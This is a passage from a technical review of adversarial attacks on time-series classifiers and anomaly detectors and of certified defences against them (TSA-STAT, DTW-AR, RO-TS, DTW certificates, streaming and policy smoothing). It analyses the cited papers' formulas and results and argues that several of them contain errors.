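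Tests of the attack covered nine datasets with 3 to 20 classes. On the two human activity datasets, WISDM and HAPT, it produced the label the attacker wanted at least 70% of the time in most settings, including against networks trained to resist FGSM, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. On a dataset of chlorine concentrations, it did no better than FGSM. Attacks computed on a convolutional network also fooled a recurrent network that the attacker had never queried, with success rates from 5.7% on pen trajectories to 89% on a simulated dataset.

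TSA-STAT succeeded against networks trained on norm-based attacks. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this training would have stopped TSA-STAT if norm-based attacks were stronger. But the networks had trained only on small changes to each reading, and TSA-STAT has no such limit. Its success shows that robustness to one threat model doesn't transfer to another, but it is little evidence of which threat model is more realistic.

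The bigger problem is that none of the four statistics depends on the order of the readings. A sine wave with two cycles in 100 readings and one with five cycles have the same mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness and kurtosis. At 100 readings a second, the first could come from walking and the second from a tremor. TSA-STAT's constraint treats them as identical, although their L2 distance is 10. The original candidates included autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but Belkhouja and Doppa kept only statistics on which the attack converged well, and autocorrelation is not in the final set.

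### The TSA-STAT certificate

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a certificate for the mean. Their procedure classifies many copies of a window with zero-mean Gaussian noise and many copies with noise whose mean is shifted. If the same label wins both counts, the procedure computes a bound δ from the two largest vote shares:

δ² = max over α of 2K(α)/(α × S).

K(α) increases with the winning margin, and S is the sum of all entries in the noise covariance matrix. The claim is that the label stays the same for every window whose mean in each channel differs from the original window's by at most δ.

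The formula has an error, which shows up in a window with one reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that S = 0.01, and the votes split 90% to 10%, the largest value of K(α)/α is 0.53 and δ is 10.3, more than a hundred times the standard deviation. For the same vote share, the Gaussian theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of 0.128. A half-space classifier changes its label just beyond that radius, so 10.3 can't be a valid bound.

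The cause is a missing inverse. The proof uses the Rényi divergence to measure how different the two noise distributions are. For Gaussians with equal covariance, this divergence is α/2 times the squared shift divided by the variance, but the paper's lemma multiplies by the variance instead. Restoring the inverse gives a δ of 0.103, slightly below the Gaussian theorem's radius. The printed formula also gives different results in different units. It allows a shift of 10.3 g if the readings are in g, but only about 0.00001 g if the same readings are in thousandths of a g.

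A corrected formula would still not support the claim. The proof compares noise distributions that differ by a constant shift in each channel, so it covers only constant shifts. Under the claimed certificate, no classifier with a positive δ could tell the two sine waves above apart, because both have a mean of zero. Belkhouja and Doppa extend the bound from the mean to the other statistics, and the extension has both problems.

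Their certified robustness figures, such as the 28% of WISDM test windows with a bound of at least 1, are therefore not guarantees. They also observe that certified accuracy falls faster with larger noise and conclude that the inputs are unstable under strong noise. The missing inverse alone would produce that pattern, because the printed bound shrinks as the variance grows. A developer who needs a guarantee against constant shifts can get one from ordinary smoothing with a random shared offset, as described earlier.

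### DTW-AR: attacks along an alignment path

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) limits the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance between the original and the altered window. A direct attack would add this distance to the label term and run gradient descent, but it would have to find the best pairing of readings again at every step. For a window of 1,000 readings, that means filling in a table of a million cells each time. It would also produce only one adversarial window, which would depend on a single pairing.

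DTW-AR instead draws one permitted pairing at random, the *alignment path*, and keeps it fixed:

1. Draw a random path and start from the unaltered window.
2. Compute the label term plus the distance between the two windows along the path.
3. Move the readings in the direction that lowers this sum, and repeat.

DTW distance is the smallest distance over all paths, so an altered window that is within the limit along the random path is also within the DTW limit. A path through two windows of 1,000 readings has at most 1,999 pairs, so each step takes little computation. Different paths lead to different adversarial windows.

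For example, an attack can start from the unaltered series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) and use the path that earlier paired it with its delayed copy. The squared differences along this path add up to 10, although the series has not changed yet. Gradient descent on this term alone would lower the sum to 0.5, at (0, 0, 1, 3, 0.5), which is nearly the delayed copy. A random path thus pulls the window towards a particular pattern of delays and stretches, and the label term adds further changes that the model is sensitive to.

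A DTW limit allows more windows than a Euclidean limit of the same size, which Belkhouja and colleagues take as a sign that DTW suits time series better. This is hard to reconcile with their starting point, that the Euclidean set can already contain windows from another class, because the larger DTW set contains those windows too. DTW can help only if series of the same class lie closer together under DTW than under Euclidean distance, so that a smaller limit is enough. They show this in a plot for one dataset, Synthetic Control. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the classes, and it does not hold for a monitor that must report delays.

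### RO-TS: training against all alignments

RO-TS applies the min-max objective of adversarial training to a distance that takes every alignment into account. Belkhouja and colleagues use the *global alignment kernel*,

k(x, x′) = sum over all paths of exp(−(distance along the path)/ν),

and turn it into a distance by taking −ν × log k. As ν approaches zero, the shortest path dominates the sum and the result approaches the DTW distance. Unlike DTW, the kernel has a gradient everywhere that doesn't jump when the best path changes.

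The series (0, 1) compared with itself has three paths. The diagonal path has a distance of 0 and the other two have a distance of 1. With ν = 1, the kernel is 1 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.74 and the distance is −0.55. With ν = 0.1, the distance is practically zero, as it should be. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the gap to DTW is at most ν times the logarithm of the number of paths. Two windows of 100 readings have more than 10⁷⁴ paths, so the gap can be as large as 172ν. A developer who wants a distance close to DTW therefore needs a very small ν.

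The training objective replaces the fixed limit with a penalty:

minimize over the weights the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ) + λ × log k(x, x + δ) ].

The attacker keeps enlarging the perturbation as long as the loss grows by more than the penalty on distance, which is weighted by λ. The windows on which the model is most vulnerable therefore get the largest perturbations. Belkhouja and colleagues call this equivalent to a fixed limit, but no single λ corresponds to the same limit for every window, so some perturbations may become large enough to change the window's true class.

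Summing over all paths at every step would be as slow as computing DTW. Sampling a few paths estimates k without bias, but the gradient of log k also involves 1/k. If two equally likely samples give 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and its reciprocal is 2, whereas the average of the two reciprocals is 5.6. The algorithm, SCAGDA, avoids most of this error with a moving average:

1. Draw a training window, add its stored perturbation, and adjust the model's weights to lower the loss.
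2. Draw another window and two random paths.
3. Use one path to update a running estimate of k for that window, with a weight of 1 − β on the old estimate and β on the new sample.
4. Use the other path and the running estimate to compute the gradient, and change the window's stored perturbation to raise the objective.

PGD training discards its perturbations after each update, while SCAGDA keeps one for every training window and improves it over time. The computation per step grows linearly with window length, not quadratically. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The theorem covers only the loss on the training windows, so it certifies nothing about new ones. The researchers also report that RO-TS produced more robust networks than earlier training methods on public datasets,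 though this empirical result, like all robust accuracy, depends on the attacks used in the test.

### Do norm-limited examples carry the wrong label?

The shared premise holds in a simple constructed case. Suppose windows differ only in their mean, which is 0 for "sitting" and 0.3 for "standing". An attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 raises the sitting mean to 0.2 and lowers the standing mean to 0.1. A model trained only on these windows learns to label the higher mean "sitting" and misclassifies every clean window. The next round of attacks then pushes the windows the other way, so training can't converge. With a limit of 0.1, the altered means are 0.1 for sitting and 0.2 for standing, so their order is unchanged and training works. Adversarial training starts to do harm once the limit exceeds half the distance between the class means.

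Belkhouja and Doppa found such small distances in real data. In the chlorine dataset, some windows from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other. They compare this with FGSM's average perturbation of about 0.3, but that figure appears to be the change per reading. Changing each of the 166 readings in a chlorine window by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 3.9, about 13 times the distance between those windows. No model can be correct and robust on both windows of such a pair at an L2 limit of 0.15, or about 0.012 per reading. The evidence from the activity dataset HAPT is weaker. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed single readings there by 1.5 or more, and many windows with different labels differ by less than that. However, this attack has no fixed limit, so the comparison is not evidence about the norm limits a developer would choose.

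Such distances show that a limit was too large for some pairs of windows, but they do not measure how many adversarial windows crossed into another class.

The second half of the premise concerns harm to training. Belkhouja and Doppa found that training against FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner lowered accuracy on clean test data, with FGSM doing the most damage. Training on TSA-STAT examples left clean accuracy unchanged or improved it. One network's accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control, and another's rose from 83% to 96% on the chlorine data. These results fit the premise but have other explanations. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when every label is right, because it pushes the model to stop using small cues that an attacker could reverse. An improvement may also come from more varied training data, whatever the reason for the variation.

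The size of the perturbation limit seems to matter more than the choice of norm. Belkhouja and Doppa used L-infinity limits of up to 0.4. In Yi Han's tests with a limit of 0.1, PGD training lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points over the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. In the CERN study, where the limits came from measured noise, it did not lower accuracy. If wrong labels were common at these smaller limits, they had little effect on accuracy.

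A more direct test could use Synthetic Control and Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, which are simulated from a known formula for each class. A researcher could compute which formula most probably produced each altered window and count how often the answer differs from the original label. The same count for TSA-STAT and DTW-AR would show whether they preserve labels any better. The premise is a sound warning against copying limits from image research, but the case for the replacements is incomplete, because TSA-STAT allows the readings to appear in a different order and DTW-AR allows everything the norm does.

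### Moving readings along the time axis

In 2023, Wang and colleagues built an attack and a defence based on the Wasserstein distance. The attack is a version of PGD for single-channel series. After each step, it brings the window back within the Wasserstein limit and then within an ordinary norm limit, which keeps individual changes from growing too large. It fooled most of the classifiers they tested on health data. The defence, a form of randomized smoothing designed for the same distance, restored some accuracy but fell well short in many cases.

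The arithmetic of such smoothing suggests one reason. Because the simple Wasserstein distance depends only on the running total of the changes, a developer can add Gaussian noise to the running total of the window and take differences to get the noisy readings. The usual theorem then bounds the L2 norm of the running total, which is never larger than the Wasserstein distance. With σ = 0.5, 100 readings and a vote share of 0.9931, the largest certified changes are:

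| Change | Noise on each reading | Noise on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a spike by one reading | height 0.87 | height 1.23 |
| Moving a spike by ten readings | height 0.87 | height 0.39 |
| Alternating between +c and −c | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Constant offset | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The guarantee improves for very short delays but almost disappears for offsets, which sensors often produce. Each reading also gets more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the vote share would probably drop.

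### From an L2 radius to a DTW radius

Liu and colleagues presented their DTW certificate for anomaly detectors at NeurIPS 2025. They apply percentile smoothing to the anomaly score, normally with the median and a denoiser, to get an L2 radius r within which the detector's decision can't change. They then convert r into a DTW radius e.

The conversion uses the *Keogh envelope*, a band around the original window. Its upper edge at each time step is the highest reading at most w steps away, and its lower edge is the lowest. For the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) with w = 1, the envelope is:

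| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper edge | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower edge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Width | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The *width* is the distance from the reading to the farther edge of the envelope. If DTW can pair only readings at most w steps apart, it must pair every reading of an altered window with an original reading inside the envelope. Any altered reading outside the envelope therefore adds to the DTW distance. The *Keogh lower bound* is the square root of the sum of the squared overshoots, the distances by which readings fall outside the envelope. The DTW distance can't be smaller than this bound. If the third reading rises from 3 to 5, the overshoot and the DTW distance are both 2. The delayed copy (0, 0, 1, 3, 1) lies inside the envelope, so its bound is 0, although its DTW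 distance is 1.

Liu and colleagues define e as the smallest Keogh bound among all windows whose L2 distance from the original exceeds r. Any window with a DTW distance below e must lie within the L2 radius r, where the detector's decision stays the same.

### An error in the radius formula

Let R be the square root of the summed squared widths and M the largest width. If r is at most R, a window can be r away and still fit inside the envelope, so e is zero. For larger r, the paper gives

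e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

The proof in the appendix assumes that the smallest perturbation that gets r away from the original moves every reading to the further edge of the envelope and puts the whole overshoot on the reading with the largest width. This assumption is made without argument and is wrong, because spreading the overshoot over all readings gives a smaller perturbation.

The reason is that each reading changes by at most its width plus its overshoot. By the triangle inequality, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the L2 norm of all the changes is at most R plus the norm of the overshoots. A window more than r away must therefore have a Keogh bound of more than r − R. A window with overshoots proportional to the widths comes as close to this value as one likes, so the correct result is

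e = r − R.

The two formulas agree when only one reading has a width above zero. Otherwise, R is larger than M and the printed radius is too large. For 50 readings with a width of 0.05 each and r = 1, R is 0.35 and M is 0.05. The printed formula gives a radius of 0.89, but the correct radius is 0.65.

The wrong step in the proof makes the theorem false. The theorem could have been true despite the error, because the Keogh bound can be well below the true DTW distance. One counterexample uses a window of 50 readings that rises by 0.0125 at each step, with w = 4, so every width is 0.05. A simple detector adds up the readings, divides by √50, and raises an alarm if the result is more than 1 above the value for this window. Median smoothing leaves this linear score unchanged, and the L2 radius is exactly 1.

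An attacker now adds 0.15 to every reading. The L2 distance is 0.15 × √50 = 1.06, and the detector raises an alarm. But DTW can pair most altered readings with the original reading four steps later, which is 0.10 lower than the altered one. Including the pairs at both ends, which differ by more, the DTW distance is at most 0.77. This contradicts the printed theorem, which guarantees that no perturbation within a DTW distance of 0.89 can change the decision. The corrected radius of 0.65 excludes this perturbation.

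The error affects the certified radii and certified scores that Liu and colleagues report, but not the share of windows with a certificate, since both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R. The printed formula overstates small radii the most, and most of the reported radii are small. With the widths above and r = 0.4, it gives 0.14 instead of the correct 0.05.

### Signals that vary quickly

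Under either formula, a window gets a certificate only if r exceeds R. Liu and colleagues use σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, so r is at most 1.23 even if the detector makes the same decision on every copy. For a window of 50 readings with a width of 0.2 each, R is 0.2 × √50 = 1.41. This exceeds the largest possible r, so the certified DTW radius is zero for any detector.

A width of 0.2 is small. The slow sine wave for which DTW looked so much better than the L2 norm has an amplitude of 1 and completes one cycle in 50 readings. It changes by up to 0.50 in four steps, and R for the whole window is about 2.8. To get any certificate, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of more than 1.1, larger than the wave's amplitude.

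A constant window is the other extreme, with widths that are all zero, so e equals r. However, warping a constant changes nothing, and the DTW distance from a constant window always equals the L2 distance. The method therefore gives its best certificates for signals on which DTW has no advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tighter lower bound on DTW could improve this.

### Results under a DTW attack

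Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight public datasets. They then attacked one detector, COUTA, with DTW-AR at a limit of 1.0. The table gives its F1 scores on four of the datasets, which are telemetry from a Mars rover (MSL), server measurements (SMD), water data and a single-channel series (UCR-1):

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | L2 defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
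|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW defence has the highest score under attack in every row, but these scores don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a guarantee in DTW distance is essential for this kind of data. The detector makes its decision before r is converted to e, so the conversion doesn't affect that decision. Their tests confirm this, since changing w from 2 to 10 changes the certified radii but not F1. The advantage over the L2 defence must come from something else, perhaps the denoiser or the use of a percentile.

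The certificates don't cover this attack either. With the default settings, COUTA's largest certified radius on these four datasets was 0.53, even by the printed formula, so no window had a guarantee at 1.0. The scores are for a single attack, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether it averaged its gradients over the smoothing noise. An attack that doesn't may fail for that reason alone. On UCR-1, the attack barely changed the F1, from 0.949 to 0.948. On MSL, the smoothed detector scored 0.706 without an attack and 0.784 with one, which suggests that scores vary between runs by nearly as much as the 0.112 gain over the L2 defence.

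#### Point-adjusted F1

All these scores are *point-adjusted*, which means that if the detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous stretch, every reading in that stretch counts as found. The reason is that anomalies usually last for many readings, and an operator needs only one alarm to notice them. False alarms are still counted one reading at a time.

The objection to the adjusted F1 is that random guessing can score well. Suppose 1,000 readings include one anomalous stretch of 100, and a detector flags 2% of all readings at random. It flags about 2 readings inside the stretch and 18 outside, so its ordinary F1 is 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one reading in the stretch, in which case all 100 count as detected and the adjusted F1 is 200/(200 + 18) = 0.92.

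UCR-1 is an extreme case. Anomalies make up 1.38% of its 44,795 test readings, or about 618, and series in this collection normally contain a single anomalous stretch. If UCR-1 does too, a detector that flags one reading in 200 at random would have a 95% chance of hitting the stretch, and would then score about 0.85, more than the L2 defence under attack. Any score above zero would also mean that the detector found the anomaly. The undefended detector's score of 0.084 would therefore reflect roughly 13,500 false alarms and not a missed anomaly, compared with about 390 false alarms for the L2 defence and 70 for the DTW defence. The defences would then differ greatly from the undefended detector in false alarms, but the table doesn't show whether an attack can hide an anomaly in this series.

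#### Certified and useless

The share of windows with a certificate can be just as misleading. These are results without an attack, before and after smoothing:

| Detector and dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Windows with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA, UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 69.43% |
| TimesNet, UCR-1 | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25.30% |
| COUTA, MSL | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.92% |
| TimesNet, solar data (SWAN) | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.56% |
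| DeepSVDDTS, water | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% |
| COUTA, credit cards | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% |

On the credit-card data, smoothing certifies almost every window but lowers F1 from 0.192 to 0.003. A detector that flags everything would also score 0.003, because anomalies make up 0.17% of the data. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an anomalous reading scores higher than a normal one, drops from 0.900 to 0.300, so the smoothed detector usually ranks normal readings as more suspicious. The certificates guarantee that an attacker can't easily change the detector's decisions, but those decisions are stable because the noise has masked whatever distinguished the anomalies.

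More noise usually gives more certificates. For COUTA on SMD, raising σ from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the share of windows with a certificate from 52% to 95%, while F1 rose from 0.504 to 0.673 at σ = 1.0 and then fell to 0.315. Liu and colleagues also report certified F1, which does penalize a useless detector because it counts an anomaly as found only if the certificate covers the attack. On SMAP, a satellite dataset, certified F1 was about 0.5 with σ = 1.0 against attacks that hide anomalies within a DTW distance of 0.2, although it would be lower with the correct radii.

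Longer windows are harder to certify. On SMD with w = 4, the share of windows with a certificate fell from 93% at 10 readings to 78% at 50 and 41% at 200. This is because the sum of the squared widths grows with every added reading, while the maximum r, set by σ and the number of noisy copies, is the same for every length.

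## From one window to a continuous stream

The certificates described so far cover one window at a time, but a deployed monitor classifies a stream of overlapping windows. For example, a fall detector might receive 100 readings a second on one channel and classify the latest 100 readings ten times a second. Each reading then appears in ten consecutive windows, so one altered reading can cause ten wrong labels.

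This matters when an alarm depends on several decisions. Suppose the detector raises an alarm after five "fall" labels in a row. If it mislabelled 1% of ordinary windows as "fall", independently of each other, five in a row would occur about once in ten billion tries. But a single spike shared by all five windows could cause the false alarm. The perturbation that Fink and colleagues found for the CERN monitor showed that a run of errors is realistic. An attacker who wants to hide a real fall may need to change only one label to interrupt the run.

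If all five windows have a certified radius of at least 1.0, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.0 in each window can stop the alarm. If even one window has no certificate, the alarm has no guarantee. How often this happens can't be calculated from a certified accuracy of 80% alone, because neighbouring windows share 90 of their 100 readings, so windows without a certificate probably come in runs.

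A developer can instead smooth the alarm itself. The software adds noise once to all 140 readings covered by the five windows, classifies each window in this noisy copy, and records whether the alarm would sound. The Gaussian theorem holds for any base model, so a vote over many such copies gives a radius for the alarm decision. The drawback is a lower vote share, which reduces the radius. If each window is labelled "fall" in 95% of the copies, all five might be labelled "fall" together in only 75%. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.34, compared with 0.82 for a single window.

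### A bound on average performance

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, give a guarantee for a model's average performance over all steps of the stream. They divide the stream into items, which can be single readings or blocks of readings, and the model uses the latest w items for each prediction. Performance at each step is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

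The attacker's budget is also an average. The L2 norms of the changes to the items may average at most ε over the stream, and the attacker decides how to divide this budget among the items. In a stronger version, the attacker can alter an item separately in each window that contains it, and the average includes every altered copy.

The defence adds Gaussian noise to the items and runs the model once per prediction, without a vote. The average performance, taken over the noise, then falls by at most

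w × ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof has four steps:

1. Changing one item by d shifts the noise distribution around it. The probability of any outcome changes by at most ψ(d), so the expected performance does too.
2. A window contains w items, so its expected performance falls by at most the sum of their values of ψ(d).
3. Each item appears in at most w windows. The average fall is therefore at most w times the average of ψ(d) over the stream.
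4. The curve ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average d, which is at most ψ(ε).

The length of the stream does not appear in the result, but the number of items per window does. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi note that they have not proved the bound tight. It can be improved for an attacker who chooses perturbations without seeing the noise. The norm of all changes in a window is at most the sum of the norms for its items, and these sums average at most wε. Applying ψ to the whole window instead of to each item therefore gives a bound of ψ(wε). With σ = 4 and ε = 1, the largest possible falls in average accuracy are:

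| Items per window | Published bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 2 | 19.9 points | 19.7 points |
| 5 | 49.7 points | 46.8 points |
| 10 | 99.5 points | 78.9 points |

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi conclude that smaller windows make a model provably more robust. Their comparison keeps item size fixed, but the overlap between windows also matters. Suppose a ten-second window contains two five-second items, and an attacker changes each item by 1.0, spread evenly over its readings. If the software predicts every second instead of every five, the same window contains ten items, each changed by 0.45. The published bound for the same perturbation then rises from 20 to 45 points.

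### Activity recognition and speech

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi tested the method on accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of six activities, such as walking and lying down. Each item was five seconds of data, or 250 readings on six channels. They also tested it on speech, using recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine joined with background noise between them. Each item there was a quarter of a second of sound. In both tests, a window had two items.

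Their attack on individual items carries unused perturbation budget forward. At each step, it searches for the smallest change to the newest item that would cause an error. It makes that change only if the average change per item so far stays within ε, and otherwise leaves the item unchanged. After ten unchanged items, it can change the next one by up to 11ε.

Smoothed models always did better under attack than the certificates guaranteed. When the attacker could alter each window separately, performance on activity recognition fell noticeably closer to the guaranteed level. That attacker needs access to the data each time the model reads it, whereas someone who interferes with the sensor can alter each reading only once.

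The noise in the activity tests was much stronger than the signals, with a standard deviation of 4 to 10 compared with 1 for the signals. A network can still recover slow features by averaging. Over the 500 readings per channel in a window, noise with σ = 4 shifts the mean by only about 0.18. Averaging may therefore be enough to distinguish lying from standing, because the direction of gravity on the sensor differs between the two, but brief events would be much harder to detect.

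### One critical moment

A bound on average accuracy offers little protection for a rare event. An hour contains 720 five-second items and about as many predictions. If a fall affects three of those predictions, getting all three wrong lowers the average accuracy by only 0.4 points, far less than the 20 points the bound allows.

The budget allows such an attack. With ε = 1, the changes over the hour can add up to 720. The three windows around the fall contain four items, so the attacker can change only those four, each by 180. This is 45 times the noise level in the example, so the noise no longer offers any protection.

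To protect the critical moment, a developer also needs a limit on how much each item can change. If that limit is c, the perturbation in a window of w items has an L2 norm of at most c√w, and an ordinary certificate for that window can cover it. The limit might come from the sensor's measuring range or from a check that rejects implausible readings.

### Attackers who learn from earlier outputs

An attacker can also watch what the model does and adapt. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The controller adds Gaussian noise once to each observation before acting, and its action influences the next observation.

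The usual proof fails here because its half-space argument requires the distribution of pairs of noisy readings to shift as a whole and keep its shape. Suppose the controller brakes if its first noisy reading is above zero. The attacker learns something about the noise from whether the controller brakes, then raises the second reading if it braked and lowers it otherwise. The two halves of the distribution therefore move in opposite directions.

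Kumar, Levine and Feizi prove that the familiar formula holds anyway. If the total reward reaches a chosen threshold with probability p without an attack, it still does so with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B limits the L2 norm of all perturbations in the whole run. With p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guaranteed probability is 74%. The proof works backwards from the last step. Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so for the worst-case outcome only the length of the remaining perturbation matters. The attacker loses nothing by moving budget from a later step to the one before. Repeating this argument leaves an attacker who spends all of B on one number in the first observation, which gives no opportunity to adapt.

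The guarantee covers the total reward, but individual actions can still change. In one round of the video game Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the average for undefended controllers under an actual attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed an optimization method that bounds the average total reward directly.

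Long runs are a problem because B covers the entire run. In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 goals, the certificate was useless. If an attacker adds a perturbation of norm 0.5σ in each round, the total norm after 25 rounds is 0.5σ × √25 = 2.5σ. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability falls from 87% for one round to 20% for 25 rounds. The formula allows for a perturbation that affects every later reward, although each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before.

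The sliding-window bound avoids this growth because an altered item stops influencing predictions once it leaves the window. This argument applies to a monitor that only observes. If a controller opens a valve because of a false reading, the tank stays fuller after the reading has left the window, so later readings change too. Policy smoothing accounts for these effects.

The certificate of an ordinary smoothed classifier holds no matter how the attacker chooses the perturbation. But the estimate of the vote share assumes that the noise is independent of the perturbation. Software that reuses the same noisy copies for overlapping windows, or starts from a known random seed, may let the attacker tailor a perturbation to that noise. Drawing fresh noise for every window prevents this.

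### Ten thousand evaluations a second

The fall detector classifies ten windows a second. With 1,000 noisy copies of each window, it needs 10,000 model evaluations a second. Image researchers usually use 100,000 copies, according to Voráček, which would require a million evaluations a second. A battery-powered wristband is unlikely to manage either rate.

Errors also accumulate over a stream. A system that certifies ten windows a second issues 864,000 certificates a day. If each certificate has at most a 0.001 probability of error, the expected number of invalid certificates is at most 864 a day, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one invalid certificate in a given minute is 45%.

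The actual number may be much lower. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on the vote share can't exceed 0.9931, so a window with a higher true share can't get an invalid certificate. An invalid certificate states too large a radius, which matters only if a perturbation exceeds the true radius. The label may still be correct.

To keep the chance of any invalid certificate in a day below 0.1%, a developer can divide 0.001 by 864,000, which gives an error probability of about 1.2 in a billion per window. The table shows the largest possible radius, when all copies agree and σ is 0.5:

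| Copies per window | Error probability per window | Evaluations a second | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 1.02 |
| 2,980 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 29,800 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1.91 |

Making the error level almost a million times stricter therefore reduces the radius by a sixth, or requires three times the computation to keep it the same. If only 950 of 1,000 copies agree, the same change reduces the radius from 0.72 to about 0.63. Using fewer copies saves more computation, but at an error probability of 0.001, fewer than ten copies can't certify any radius, even if they all agree.

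#### Stopping early

A sequential test draws copies only until it can decide whether a window is robust at a chosen radius. The developer can't recompute the usual bound after every copy and stop at the first good result, because each check of the votes adds another chance of error. One remedy Voráček describes is to check only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, and divide the permitted error among the checks.

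Another test uses an imaginary bet. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the vote share must exceed Φ(1) = 0.841. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the share were exactly 0.841. At fair odds, the stake has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000, so reaching it is grounds to conclude that the true share is higher and certify the window. With Voráček's betting rule, the stake reaches 1,000 after 55 copies if they all agree, so the fall detector would need 550 evaluations a second.

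In tests on CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide on a radius of 0.5 and 2,169 for a radius of 1.25. With a retrained network, the average for a radius of 0.5 rose to 2,206, so savings measured on one model may not carry over to another.

The test checks only one radius and does not find the largest one that would pass. Its running time also varies. If the true vote share is 0.85, just above the required 0.841, the test needs tens of thousands of copies. A live system has to limit the number of copies and abstain when it reaches that limit. An attacker could try to push many windows close to the threshold, which would use up the available computation or cause many abstentions.

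Running the model on a single noisy copy, as in the streaming method of Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, needs only ten evaluations a second. But if the model labels 90% of noisy copies correctly, a single copy gives the wrong label one time in ten, while a vote over many copies would almost always be right. Using a single copy also means giving up guarantees for individual windows.

Another way to reduce computation is to certify only the windows that raise an alarm. This can show that a small perturbation didn't cause the alarm, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who hides a fall, because the window containing that fall raises no alarm and so is never certified.

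## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

PGD training lowered clean accuracy slightly in Yi Han's tests and not at all in the CERN study. Accuracy can fall partly because a robust model has to give up cues that help on clean data but that an attacker could reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for one simple kind of data, the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is unavoidable, however much training data the developer has.

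### A hundred weak readings and a reliable one

Their data model translates directly into a sensor example in which each window comes from either walking or sitting. A window contains 100 readings with a mean of 0.3 for walking and −0.3 for sitting, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single reading identifies the activity correctly only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is correct in Φ(3) = 99.9% of windows.

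An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.6 can swap the two means by lowering every walking reading by 0.6 and raising every sitting reading by 0.6. Classifying by the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

The window also contains one reliable reading, which is either +1 or −1 and has the right sign 95% of the time. The attacker can reduce its magnitude from 1 to 0.4 but can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this reading is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

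Even a cleverer classifier can't combine the two. Suppose there are 1,000 windows of each activity. In 50 of the clean sitting windows, the reliable reading wrongly points to walking while the weak readings point to sitting. The attack produces the same combination in 950 of the 1,000 walking windows, and their weak readings then have exactly the same distribution as in those 50, so no classifier can tell the two groups apart. A classifier that labels both groups "sitting" gets the 50 clean windows right and the 950 attacked ones wrong, which is 19 attacked windows wrong for every clean window right.

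Tsipras and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. If the reliable reading is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. If clean accuracy is 95%, robust accuracy can also reach 95%.

They also prove that, when the weak readings have a slightly higher mean (0.4 for 100 readings), ordinary training produces a linear classifier that relies on those readings and has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces one that relies on the single reliable reading instead.

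### Which premises hold for sensors

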